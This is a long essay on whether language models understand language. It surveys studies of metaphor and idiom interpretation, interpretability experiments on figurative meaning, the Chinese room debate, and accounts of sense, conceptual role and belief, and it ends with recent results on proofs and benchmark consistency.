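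*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) suggests that the answer may depend on the model. The study tests whether a model's different answers fit a single set of underlying beliefs. Describing early models this way was not always useful, but highly capable models were coherent enough that the description predicted their behaviour well. The study's tests used single decisions, and according to the paper, a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that models have beliefs. Most of the tests on names used older or much smaller models than the leading ones of late 2026, so the failure rates in those tests may be a poor guide to current systems.

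Even perfect consistency would not show that a model was thinking of a real object. Anyone who knows the stories can apply facts about Superman to Clark Kent, although neither name refers to a real person. The two-name test can show that a model treats two names as referring to one thing, but whether the model's states are about that thing depends on what grounds them.

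## Figurative language in language models

"Juliet is the sun" looks like the identity statement "The morning star is Venus", but it is a metaphor. When two names refer to one thing, ordinary facts should carry over from one to the other, so reading Romeo's line as an identity would imply that Juliet is about 150 million kilometres away. In a metaphor, most facts about the source should not carry over. To handle the line as a metaphor, a language model would have to keep Juliet as the thing the sentence is about and select what suits her, such as the sun's brightness, without inferring that she is made of hot gas.

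A good explanation of this line is weak evidence that a model can do this, because critics and students have explained it in print many times. A better test uses metaphors the model is unlikely to have seen.

### Metaphors from Serbian poems

*Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* (Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak, 2023) reports a test using English translations of 55 metaphors from Serbian poems, such as "A cemetery is a sad theatre". In March 2023 the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for a short interpretation of each, and 39 American students did the same task. Three raters, who did not know that a machine had written some of the answers, gave full marks when an interpretation ascribed fitting properties of the source to the target. GPT-4 scored higher than every student. The researchers found 19 of the translations online, but GPT-4's advantage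 was no greater on those. The result shows that GPT-4 could usually select suitable features, but not that it was better than a careful reader, because the students were working for course credit.

The researchers also reversed the metaphors, for example turning "A man is a butterfly" into "A butterfly is a man". The students interpreted half of the reversed sentences as if they were in the original order, for instance by explaining how a man changes as he grows. GPT-4 did this 56 percent of the time, mostly with the same metaphors as the students (a correlation of 0.79). Such switches were very rare when the order was normal. So GPT-4, like the students, often chose the target that made better sense instead of simply taking the first noun.

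GPT-4 also interpreted eight short poems that were not available when OpenAI trained it. A poet who didn't know that a machine had written the interpretations rated seven of them excellent and one good, although three of the poems were his own. He complained that the unknown critic was "weak on evocation" and guessed that it might be an AI program.

However, Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?* describes a study in which ChatGPT struggled with new and inverted colour metaphors. Colour-blind people did about as well as people with normal colour vision, so being unable to see colours probably doesn't fully explain ChatGPT's difficulty.

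### Words in common

A model can sometimes get the right answer without interpreting the metaphor. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) tested seven models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Mistral families on five collections of sentence pairs. The models had to judge whether the second sentence followed from the first. For example, "She remembers everything, no matter how insignificant" follows from "Her mind is a steel trap". They then had another model rewrite the metaphorical sentences in literal language.

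The larger models usually did worse on the literal versions, which should have been easier if the metaphors were what made the task hard. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-72B, the best model overall. The last two columns give the average number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence of a pair into the other.

| Collection | Correct, metaphorical | Correct, literal | Edits, metaphorical | Edits, literal |
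|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4% | 88.6% | 6 | 24 |
| IMPLI | 95.0% | 87.6% | 12 | 35 |
| FLUTE | 87.5% | 86.7% | 24 | 37 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2% | 80.6% | 27 | 36 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5% | 88.6% | 101 | 108 |

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that shared words and sentence length affect language models' performance more than metaphor does. They attribute the models' apparent understanding of metaphor to such surface features, along with linguistic knowledge and the examples in the prompt. In one pair, for example, the sentences differ only in their last word, "blunder" or "splendor", so a model could answer by comparing those two words.

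The study gives good reason to distrust high scores on these collections, but its conclusion is too strong. Meta4XNLI, the only collection of naturally written text, has the least similar sentences, yet the model still got 90.5 percent right. Some of the literal versions were also faulty. One replaced "She was Chanel's muse" with a statement that she worked as a model. It no longer followed that she was a muse, but the researchers' scoring still treated that inference as correct. Contrasting linguistic knowledge with understanding metaphor is also odd, because knowing what "steel trap" suggests about a mind is part of both.

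Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing*, looked more directly at which features models select. "The computer is a turtle" should suggest that the computer is slow, not that it will live a long time. The researchers converted interpretations by seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, into lists of numbers and measured how far these were from human interpretations. Some of the models' interpretations departed from the intended feature. But the distances have no absolute scale, so we can't tell from them how often a model chose the wrong feature.

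A similar problem affects attempts to measure whether a model registers a metaphor as new. Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, found that people tended to rate metaphorical words as more novel when models gave them a lower probability. But Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, found that a word's rarity alone predicted the ratings better, with a correlation of 0.66 against at most 0.45 for fully trained models. A model may give "arrested" a low probability in "The arrested water shone and danced" largely because the word is uncommon.

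Neither the Serbian test nor the study of surface features included the leading models of late 2026. *Do Large Language Models Perform Well on Comprehending Poetic Logic* (2026) tested models somewhat newer than theirs on modern Chinese poetry. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 74 points overall, 85 for ordering lines and 79 for filling in missing images. GPT-5.1, which answered without first writing out its reasoning, averaged 47. These tasks require a sense of how images fit together, but a model could do well on them without keeping track of what each metaphor is about.

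### Which sentences seem alike

Two readers can give a sentence similar marks and still differ about which other sentences resemble it. Bollepally, Sloman-Moll and Yamauchi (2026), in *Can LLMs Interpret Figurative Language as Humans Do?*, compared people and models in both respects. Their 240 sentences included idioms, sarcasm and slang such as "This food is gas", as well as ordinary statements. Students and four models (GPT-4, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B) rated the sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as how sarcastic or sentimental they were. The researchers then calculated how far apart each pair of sentences was:

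*d*(*i*, *j*) = √ Σₖ (*r*ᵢₖ − *r*ⱼₖ)²

Here *r*ᵢₖ is the rating of sentence *i* on question *k*. Two sentences are close if they received similar ratings on all 40 questions.

A revised version, *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), reports results for 211 students. When GPT-4 was given the same instructions as the students, its average ratings correlated with theirs at 0.74 overall, and its distances between sentences correlated at 0.63. The distances differed most for idioms and slang. The revision also compares three Gemma models of increasing size, up to Gemma 4 31B, and finds no consistent improvement. The newest was closer to people on sarcasm and slang, but agreement on emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the series.

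Bollepally and colleagues call these patterns "representational" but calculated them from ratings, not activations. Sentences that are alike in the models' ratings are not always alike in the students' ratings, which could be because models and students represent the sentences differently or because they use the rating scale differently.

### Where an idiom gets its meaning

Other researchers have looked inside the networks. Idioms are convenient to start with because, unlike Romeo's metaphor, they have a fixed figurative meaning. In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025), Oh, Huang and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". "Old" and "sick" fit the figurative reading, while "angry" and "mad" fit the literal one. For each of 245 idioms, they added up the probabilities of 20 figurative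 continuations and of 20 literal ones.

To find where the figurative reading came from, researchers replaced the activations at the idiom's words with average values, one layer at a time. Replacing them in the early layers favoured the literal reading. This shift was largest at an early attention step, where the network brings in information from other words. Replacing the activations there made figurative continuations less likely by 0.30 and literal ones more likely by 0.16. It had much less effect on plain sentences about dying or kicking a container.

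The researchers also copied activations from parts of the network that seemed to handle idioms into the sentence "He would kick the container because he was so". Figurative continuations rose by 0.17 on average and literal ones fell by 0.29, though the effect varied greatly between idioms. Copying activations from randomly chosen parts had almost no effect.

The network still kept the literal reading available. Information passing through the next word, "because", mainly favoured the figurative reading, while information going directly from the idiom to the end of the sentence mainly favoured the literal one. When the researchers replaced the information on the direct route with information from a sentence about dying, the probability of literal continuations fell by as much as 0.25. When the idiom followed a sentence about a vending machine eating the man's coins, later layers moved the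 interpretation towards kicking a container. Tests on three other small models gave similar results.

Gomes (2025) studied how Gemma 2 2B recognizes an idiom in *Anatomy of an Idiom*. He compared the activations for "That was a piece of cake" with those for "That was easy". By the fifth layer, their similarity was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For altered versions such as "That was a slice of cake", the similarity stayed below about 0.45. He then replaced connections in the network one at a time with those from an altered sentence and recorded which ones changed the similarity.

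Most of the important connections between words were in the first three layers. One attention head, a component that lets a word draw on earlier words, played a part in six of the eight idioms examined. It matched "bucket" strongly with "kicked" and "boat" strongly with "missed", but matched the swapped pairs only weakly, so it was not responding to a feature that all idioms share.

Eight idioms in one small model are a narrow basis for general claims, and Gomes had to use some judgement in deciding which connections counted. Still, his results suggest that the network learns each idiom separately, much as people learn a second meaning for a word. That makes idioms a poor guide to new metaphors, such as calling Juliet the sun, because a new metaphor has no set meaning to look up as "kick the bucket" does.

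### Unfriendly pavements

Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, searched for something more general, a difference in activations between metaphorical and literal sentences of many kinds. They used short sentences such as "The wit is dry" and "The skin is dry", and models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. The two kinds of sentence formed fairly distinct groups in the activations at the full stop. The researchers then identified a small part of the activations that seemed to carry the difference, and replaced it:

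*h*′ = *h* − *Ph* + *Pm*

Here *h* is the original list of activations, *P* selects the part to replace, and *m* is the average for the target kind of sentence. In tests on single pairs of sentences, exchanging this part changed the model's label from "literal" to "metaphoric", or the reverse, in 64 to 84 percent of cases, depending on the model. A part learned from eight topics together, including temperature and taste, generally worked better than parts learned from a single topic. This suggests that the models represent something common to different metaphors.

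The researchers also asked models to explain adjectives. Llama 3.1 8B explained "icy" in "The pavement was icy" as "extremely cold and slippery" without the change and "extremely cold and unfriendly" with it. But the method was much less reliable here, even when the researchers made the change five times as strong. Literal explanations became metaphorical in 12 to 52 percent of cases, depending on the model and method, and metaphorical ones became literal in only 3 to 28 percent. Another model judged most of the explanations, and its judgments matched a human's on 79 of the 100 that the researchers checked.

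This is good evidence that the network uses the difference between literal and figurative readings rather than merely containing it. But many of the metaphors were familiar, such as "warm welcome", where the adjective has a second meaning listed in dictionaries. So the change may have made the model choose a different meaning of "icy" without making it think of a pavement as like an unfriendly person.

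### Two readings, and perhaps two subjects

Romeo has one person in mind and thinks of her in a new way. In the idiom experiments, both readings of "He would kick the bucket" are about the same man, but they describe different events. In one he kicks a container, and in the other he dies. The separate routes that Oh and colleagues found are therefore evidence that the network interprets the same words in two ways, but not yet that it thinks about the same thing in two ways.

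The pavement example comes closer, since the noun stayed the same while the description changed. But the researchers left "pavement" in the prompt and asked only about "icy", so the model did not need a lasting representation of the pavement to give either answer.

A more demanding experiment could use a story that gives Juliet's family, her age and what she did at the ball, and ends with Romeo calling her the sun. Researchers would look for one state in the model that represents Juliet and another that makes it read Romeo's remark figuratively. Changing the second state should alter what the model concludes from the remark, but not its answers about Juliet's family and age. Replacing the state for Juliet with one for Rosaline, whom Romeo loved before her, should make the model conclude that Rosaline outshines everyone else. If both changes worked, they would be much stronger evidence that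 the model was keeping track of one person and representing her in two ways.

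## Understanding

People can refer to things they barely understand. Putnam's word "elm" refers to elms, although he can't tell them from beeches. A forester who knows how elms grow and which diseases kill them understands the word much better, but he refers to elms just as successfully as she does.

People can also understand without referring. An astronomer who had mastered Le Verrier's theory of Vulcan could explain why another planet seemed to be affecting Mercury's orbit, calculate when Vulcan should pass in front of the sun, and say what would count against the theory. He understood it well, but there was no such planet for him to refer to.

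Understanding a word, a sentence or a theory means grasping its meaning well enough to use it, for example by drawing conclusions from it, applying it to new cases and noticing mistakes. Understanding comes in degrees, and it depends more on how someone thinks of a thing than on whether the thing exists. So even if a language model's words refer to Venus and its internal states are about Venus, the model may understand very little about the planet. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-processing researchers split about evenly in a 2022 survey on whether language models could understand language.

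### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that computers do not understand responds to claims about a program written at Yale in the 1970s, which answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but a reader can tell that he didn't, and the program could also answer questions like this. Some researchers concluded that it literally understood the stories.

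Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagines that he is locked in a room with a large stock of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in more Chinese characters, and the rules tell him which ones to pass back, identifying them only by their shapes. The people outside call what they pass in "stories" and "questions". His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand a word of them. His argument can be put like this:

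1. A program works on symbols only by their shapes.
2. The shape of a symbol does not connect it with what it stands for.
3. Searle could follow the program while thinking of the Chinese word for "hamburger" only as a squiggle.
4. He would be aware that he understood no Chinese.
5. Nothing else that runs the program gains any understanding from it that he lacks.
6. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

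Premise 2 concerns reference, because it is the claim that shapes don't link the word to hamburgers. Premise 3 concerns the manner of apprehension, because Searle has no way of thinking of the things the stories describe. Premise 4 concerns consciousness. One of these can be present without another. Suppose someone tells Searle in an English note that a certain squiggle stands for whatever she had for lunch. He could then use the squiggle to refer to her lunch without knowing whether it was a hamburger or a bowl of soup.

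In 2010 Searle wrote that the Chinese room shows that a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support this claim. Someone could accept that a program produces no conscious experience and still hold that it produces understanding. Searle's separate argument from aspectual shape was meant to rule this out, but it depends on doubtful premises.

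### Whether the whole room understands

According to the systems reply, Searle does not understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a larger system that does. The system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of characters.

Searle answers that he could memorize the rules and the characters, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He adds that the reply assumes that the system understands. He says that if inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too.

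Searle's critics deny that he would become the system by memorizing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers David Cole and Ned Block think the result would be more like two people in one head. Cole imagines someone asking in Chinese how tall the speaker is, what he had for breakfast and what he thinks of Mao. The answers would not describe Searle's height, breakfast or opinions. If anyone understood the questions, it would be a different person, created by the running program. Searle's failure to understand would then not be evidence about whether this person understood. The philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks Searle never adequately answered this point. The physicist Roger Penrose replies that if the entire population of India carried out the program together, it would be very implausible that some disembodied understanding resulted.

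The critics have the stronger argument here. Searle's ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence that nothing produced by running the program would understand it, so premise 5 is unsupported. But Cole's argument is about who would understand if there were any understanding, and it gives no reason to think there is.

Current systems raise the same question about where to look for understanding. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an "agentic" language model as a model together with a "harness", ordinary code that writes prompts, keeps track of the task and runs tools. If such a system uses stored notes to work through a long task, the model alone may be the wrong candidate for understanding, just as Searle is without his rule book.

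### Robots and brains

Another reply is that a computer shut in a room would understand nothing, but one placed in a robot with a camera, arms and legs could learn what hamburgers are by seeing and handling them. Searle first observes that this concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

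Jerry Fodor replied in 1980 that Searle had found one wrong way to connect symbols with the world, through a man in the robot's head, and had wrongly concluded that no connection would work. This is a good reply, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right connection was. It works best against premise 2, since externalists think reference depends on such connections. It does less to show that the robot thinks of hamburgers as food, or as anything else. Stevan Harnad, who posed the symbol grounding problem, thinks that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding.

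In the brain simulator reply, a program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she reads a story and answers questions about it. Searle responds by imagining that he operates water pipes, arranged like her neurons, instead of using a rule book. Following the program, he opens and closes the valves, and the right answers come out. He thinks it is obvious that neither he nor the pipes understand Chinese.

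This answer is weaker than it looks, because in the original room Searle could report that he didn't understand, but here he only operates the valves, so his case rests on the intuition that plumbing cannot understand anything. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland give a reason to distrust such intuitions. Light is an electromagnetic wave, but someone who waves a magnet in a dark room might conclude otherwise, because the magnet moves far too slowly to produce visible light. The room has a similar problem of scale. A fairly small language model, with a billion adjustable numbers, needs roughly two billion additions and multiplications to produce one token. A person doing one a second would take more than sixty years, and it is hard to have a reliable intuition about whether such a process could amount to understanding.

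Searle's view also faces a difficulty with an imagined case in which surgeons replace a Chinese speaker's neurons one by one with devices that do the same job, and her behaviour never changes. On his view, she might at some point stop meaning anything by her words, but it is hard to say when this would happen or whether she would notice. Searle holds that understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain, and that other materials might have them too. He doesn't say what these powers are, so his view can't settle whether she still understands.

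Language models do not simulate brains, so the reply would not show that they understand even if it succeeded. The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the Chinese room understands nothing, because they thought it used the wrong kind of computation. They believed that the brain works by transforming vectors. Language models also do this, although the two may have little else in common.

### Sense in a list of numbers

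If these replies leave open whether a machine could understand, we need an account of what would be enough for understanding. One candidate is a grasp of sense. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) applies Frege's and Russell's theories to the vectors inside language models. He concludes that if meaning is only reference, the vectors of a model trained on text have no meaning unless they refer indirectly. But they may have sense.

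Schüle lists eight properties that Frege ascribed to sense, and thinks the vectors share nearly all of them. For example, different people can share a sense, and models trained on similar text tend to form similar vectors. He finds one property most open to dispute, which is that anyone who knows the language well enough can grasp the sense. He says that if we credit a model with knowing the language, then it understands the sense of a word.

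The comparison between vectors and senses leaves out Frege's test for telling senses apart, which is whether someone could reasonably accept one thought and doubt the other. Vectors differ much more often than senses do. Writing "color" instead of "colour" changes a model's activations, but nobody could reasonably believe that a flag's colour is red and doubt that its color is. The vector for "evening star" also changes with the surrounding sentence, even when the phrase has the same sense. Schüle would need to say which differences between vectors are differences of sense.

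Containing a sense is also different from grasping one. Schüle recognizes that vectors do nothing until a model uses them, and a printout of all of them would not understand anything. But to argue that the model grasps the senses it contains, he assumes that it is competent in the language, which is much of what the sceptic denies. He makes a fairly good case that a network could store something like sense, and a weaker one that it understands what it stores.

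### Concepts defined by other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that most of a concept's meaning lies in its conceptual role, or its relations to other concepts. Their main example is "postage stamp". A stamp need not look like the typical one everyone can picture, since a country could make its stamps out of clear glass, or make one larger than a house for a very large parcel. Something is a stamp, roughly, because people pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. On this view, a model that connects stamps with payment, letters and delivery in the right ways already has much of the concept.

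A model can learn these connections from text because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which is possible because gravity produced those movements. They treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, though they do not deny that it matters for some concepts.

This account explains how the astronomer could understand the theory of Vulcan. Piantadosi and Hill also say that having the right relations between concepts lets a person determine what a word refers to, but Putnam's concepts of elms and beeches have the same relations, even though his two words refer to different trees. This is a problem for conceptual role as a theory of reference, but as a theory of understanding it correctly implies that Putnam doesn't understand either word very well.

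How much a model must do to have the right relations is less clear. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that theories of this kind traditionally also require sensitivity to which conclusions follow from a thought and how concepts combine, so it isn't enough that "letter" is a likely word after "stamp". The model that could describe Daphne Barrington but couldn't name her from the same description had learned, at best, part of what it is for her to be the film's director.

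Searle could object that his rule book might contain all of these relations and he would still understand nothing. But on this account, the relations must hold among the states of whatever understands, and in the room they hold among the symbols and rules Searle uses, not among his own concepts. Piantadosi and Hill can therefore use the systems reply. They also think it is a mistake to rule out understanding because of how a model was trained, since we can tell which relations it has learned only from its internal states.

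### Starting from behaviour

According to Dennett's interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if they explain its behaviour well, whatever its internal structure. Treating a system this way is taking what he calls the "intentional stance". For example, someone playing against a chess computer does well to assume that it wants to win and knows how the pieces move. David Chalmers says a system has a "quasi-belief" when we can interpret its behaviour as if it had a belief, which leaves open whether it really has one.

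Searle discussed a similar view held by the computer scientist John McCarthy, who wrote that even thermostats can have beliefs. Searle thinks any theory with this consequence must be false, because the study of the mind begins from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not. A follower of Dennett can reply that we can predict a thermostat just as well by thinking about its switch, so talk of beliefs adds almost nothing. Such talk adds a great deal with a language model, because nobody can predict its answers by working through billions of multiplications.

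Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a much stronger conclusion:

1. When someone asks ChatGPT what the capital of France is, it understands the question and answers it.
2. Mental capacities come in networks. Answering a question requires knowledge, for example, and knowledge requires belief.
3. So ChatGPT has knowledge and beliefs, and by similar steps it has desires and intentions.

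They leave consciousness out of the argument and reject the common objection that a language model is "just" a program that completes text. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is only that, and a van Gogh painting is more than pigment in oil. They are right to reject the objection, because the fact that a system predicts tokens doesn't show that it does nothing else.

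The argument is weakest at its first step. In the 1960s, people also attributed understanding to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot. Cappelen and Dever answer that the impression of understanding soon disappears with ELIZA but lasts with current models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* objects that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a lasting impression may still be wrong. The first objection is weak, because people also lose track in long conversations. The second is stronger, because a better imitation would also leave a more lasting impression.

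The word "answer" is also ambiguous. In an ordinary sense, Dennett's computer with an encyclopedia loaded into it answers questions about dinosaurs, but this does not imply that it knows anything. If only a knower can "answer" a question, a sceptic will not agree that we can simply observe ChatGPT answering questions. Cappelen and Dever reply that people who say "ChatGPT understands the question" are not speaking loosely or pretending. Cappelen and Dever may be right about what people mean, but people can mean something literally and be mistaken.

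### When failures count

Many sceptics argue from the mistakes that language models make. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine this argument, which they call the robustness strategy. They compare it to the case of a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor should suspect that the student has memorized the answers. Similarly, if a model solves a problem but fails on a slightly changed version, we should be less confident that it has the ability it seemed to have.

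Grzankowski and colleagues accept this form of reasoning but argue that a failure often has another explanation. A model may have an ability and be unable to show it, as a tired person may make a mistake in grammar without having forgotten the rule. For example, models were notoriously bad at counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", instead of as separate letters. The mistake would then come from the form of the input rather than from an inability to count.

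People also make systematic mistakes about things they understand. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", though they know that the Ark was Noah's. We don't conclude from this that they can't understand questions. Early and small language models often made the same mistake.

In the other common argument, the etiological strategy, critics try to explain away a model's apparent understanding by describing how it came to behave as it does. Grzankowski and colleagues think both strategies are powerful but neither is decisive. They defend the modest view that people have some reason to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, though further evidence could overturn that reason. They recommend more caution about attributing conscious experience.

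Their view is reasonable as long as those who explain a failure away have evidence for the explanation. The tokens provide such evidence in the case of "strawberry", because they explain why spelling in particular should be hard. Without such evidence, anyone could defend any machine by saying that it had an ability it could not show.

### Hard proofs and easy questions

By late 2026, language models were doing things that very few people can do, but they still made mistakes that most people would not. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis extends an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues,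 2026) cites this proof, along with computer-checked progress that OpenAI made with AI on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The paper examines how reliably the same kinds of model handle easy questions.

The researchers gave 18 models 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers chose originals that at least one earlier model had got wrong and at least three out of four people had got right. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also measured how often a model would answer every question in a group correctly four times in a row. By this standard, the same five models averaged 86 percent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached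 92 percent.

Much of this drop comes from requiring sixteen correct answers in a row. A model that was right 97 percent of the time, with its errors spread at random, would do that only about 61 percent of the time. The models did much better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. People working without tools answered 91 percent of the original questions correctly, but the researchers asked each person each question only once, so there is no human score to compare with the 86 percent.

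About 73 percent of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, such as by miscounting objects or misjudging an arrow's direction. More time to reason did little to reduce these errors. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67 to 70 percent on visual ones. This supports the comparison with poor eyesight, since a short-sighted person who miscounts the mugs still understands the question.

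In 8 percent of the wrong answers, a model either answered the familiar version of a question instead of the one it was asked, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed, or accepted a false premise. Such answers suggest that the model recognized the riddle without following the changed version. But people made similar errors. When the researchers asked about an event that never happened, three out of four people named a real treaty.

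### What the accounts make of both

For Searle, neither the proof nor the mistakes bear on whether the models understand. A program that checks proofs in Lean clearly works on symbols by their form, and Searle could in principle have done Claude's calculations by hand without learning that they had anything to do with prime numbers. His position is consistent, but it means that understanding, as he conceives it, does not help explain how a system can find a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than a century, so we would need another word for whatever does explain it.

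The proof is much better evidence of understanding if conceptual role is enough. Nobody has seen or touched a prime number, so it is hard to argue that mathematicians understand primes through some contact with them that a language model lacks. Mathematicians seem to grasp how primes are related to other mathematical objects, and finding a new proof requires a great deal of this grasp. Alpöge worked with the model, so some of it was his. The mistakes on easy tasks are also unsurprising on this account, because a system can have a rich network of mathematical concepts but only a weak connection between "mug" and what mugs look like in a crowded picture.

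The mistakes matter more if understanding is a grasp of sense. Someone who grasps the thought behind a question should still be able to answer it when the names are changed or the clauses reordered. Yet failing one question in a group only weakly predicted that a model would fail the others, and in most of the groups where the best models made a mistake, only one question caused trouble. Such a mistake is some evidence that the model's grasp of the question was incomplete if the question was entirely in words, but not if the trouble was with the picture.

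An interpreter who follows Dennett would find it natural to say that Claude was looking for a proof and knew which steps might lead to one. She would find it harder to interpret a model that answers three versions of a question correctly and gets the fourth wrong, because no ordinary set of beliefs predicts this. But she could still predict most of what the best models do, and her predictions about people sometimes fail too.

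Cappelen and Dever deny that mistakes show the absence of a mind, since children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody doubts that they have thoughts. But if no failure could count against understanding, it would be odd for every success to count in favour of it. They could answer that there are many ways to fail at a task one can do, but few ways to succeed at a task one can't. This is convincing for a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which no system could find by luck or copy from its training text. It is much less convincing for their own example of naming the capital of France, because a printed list of countries and their capitals would also give the answer.
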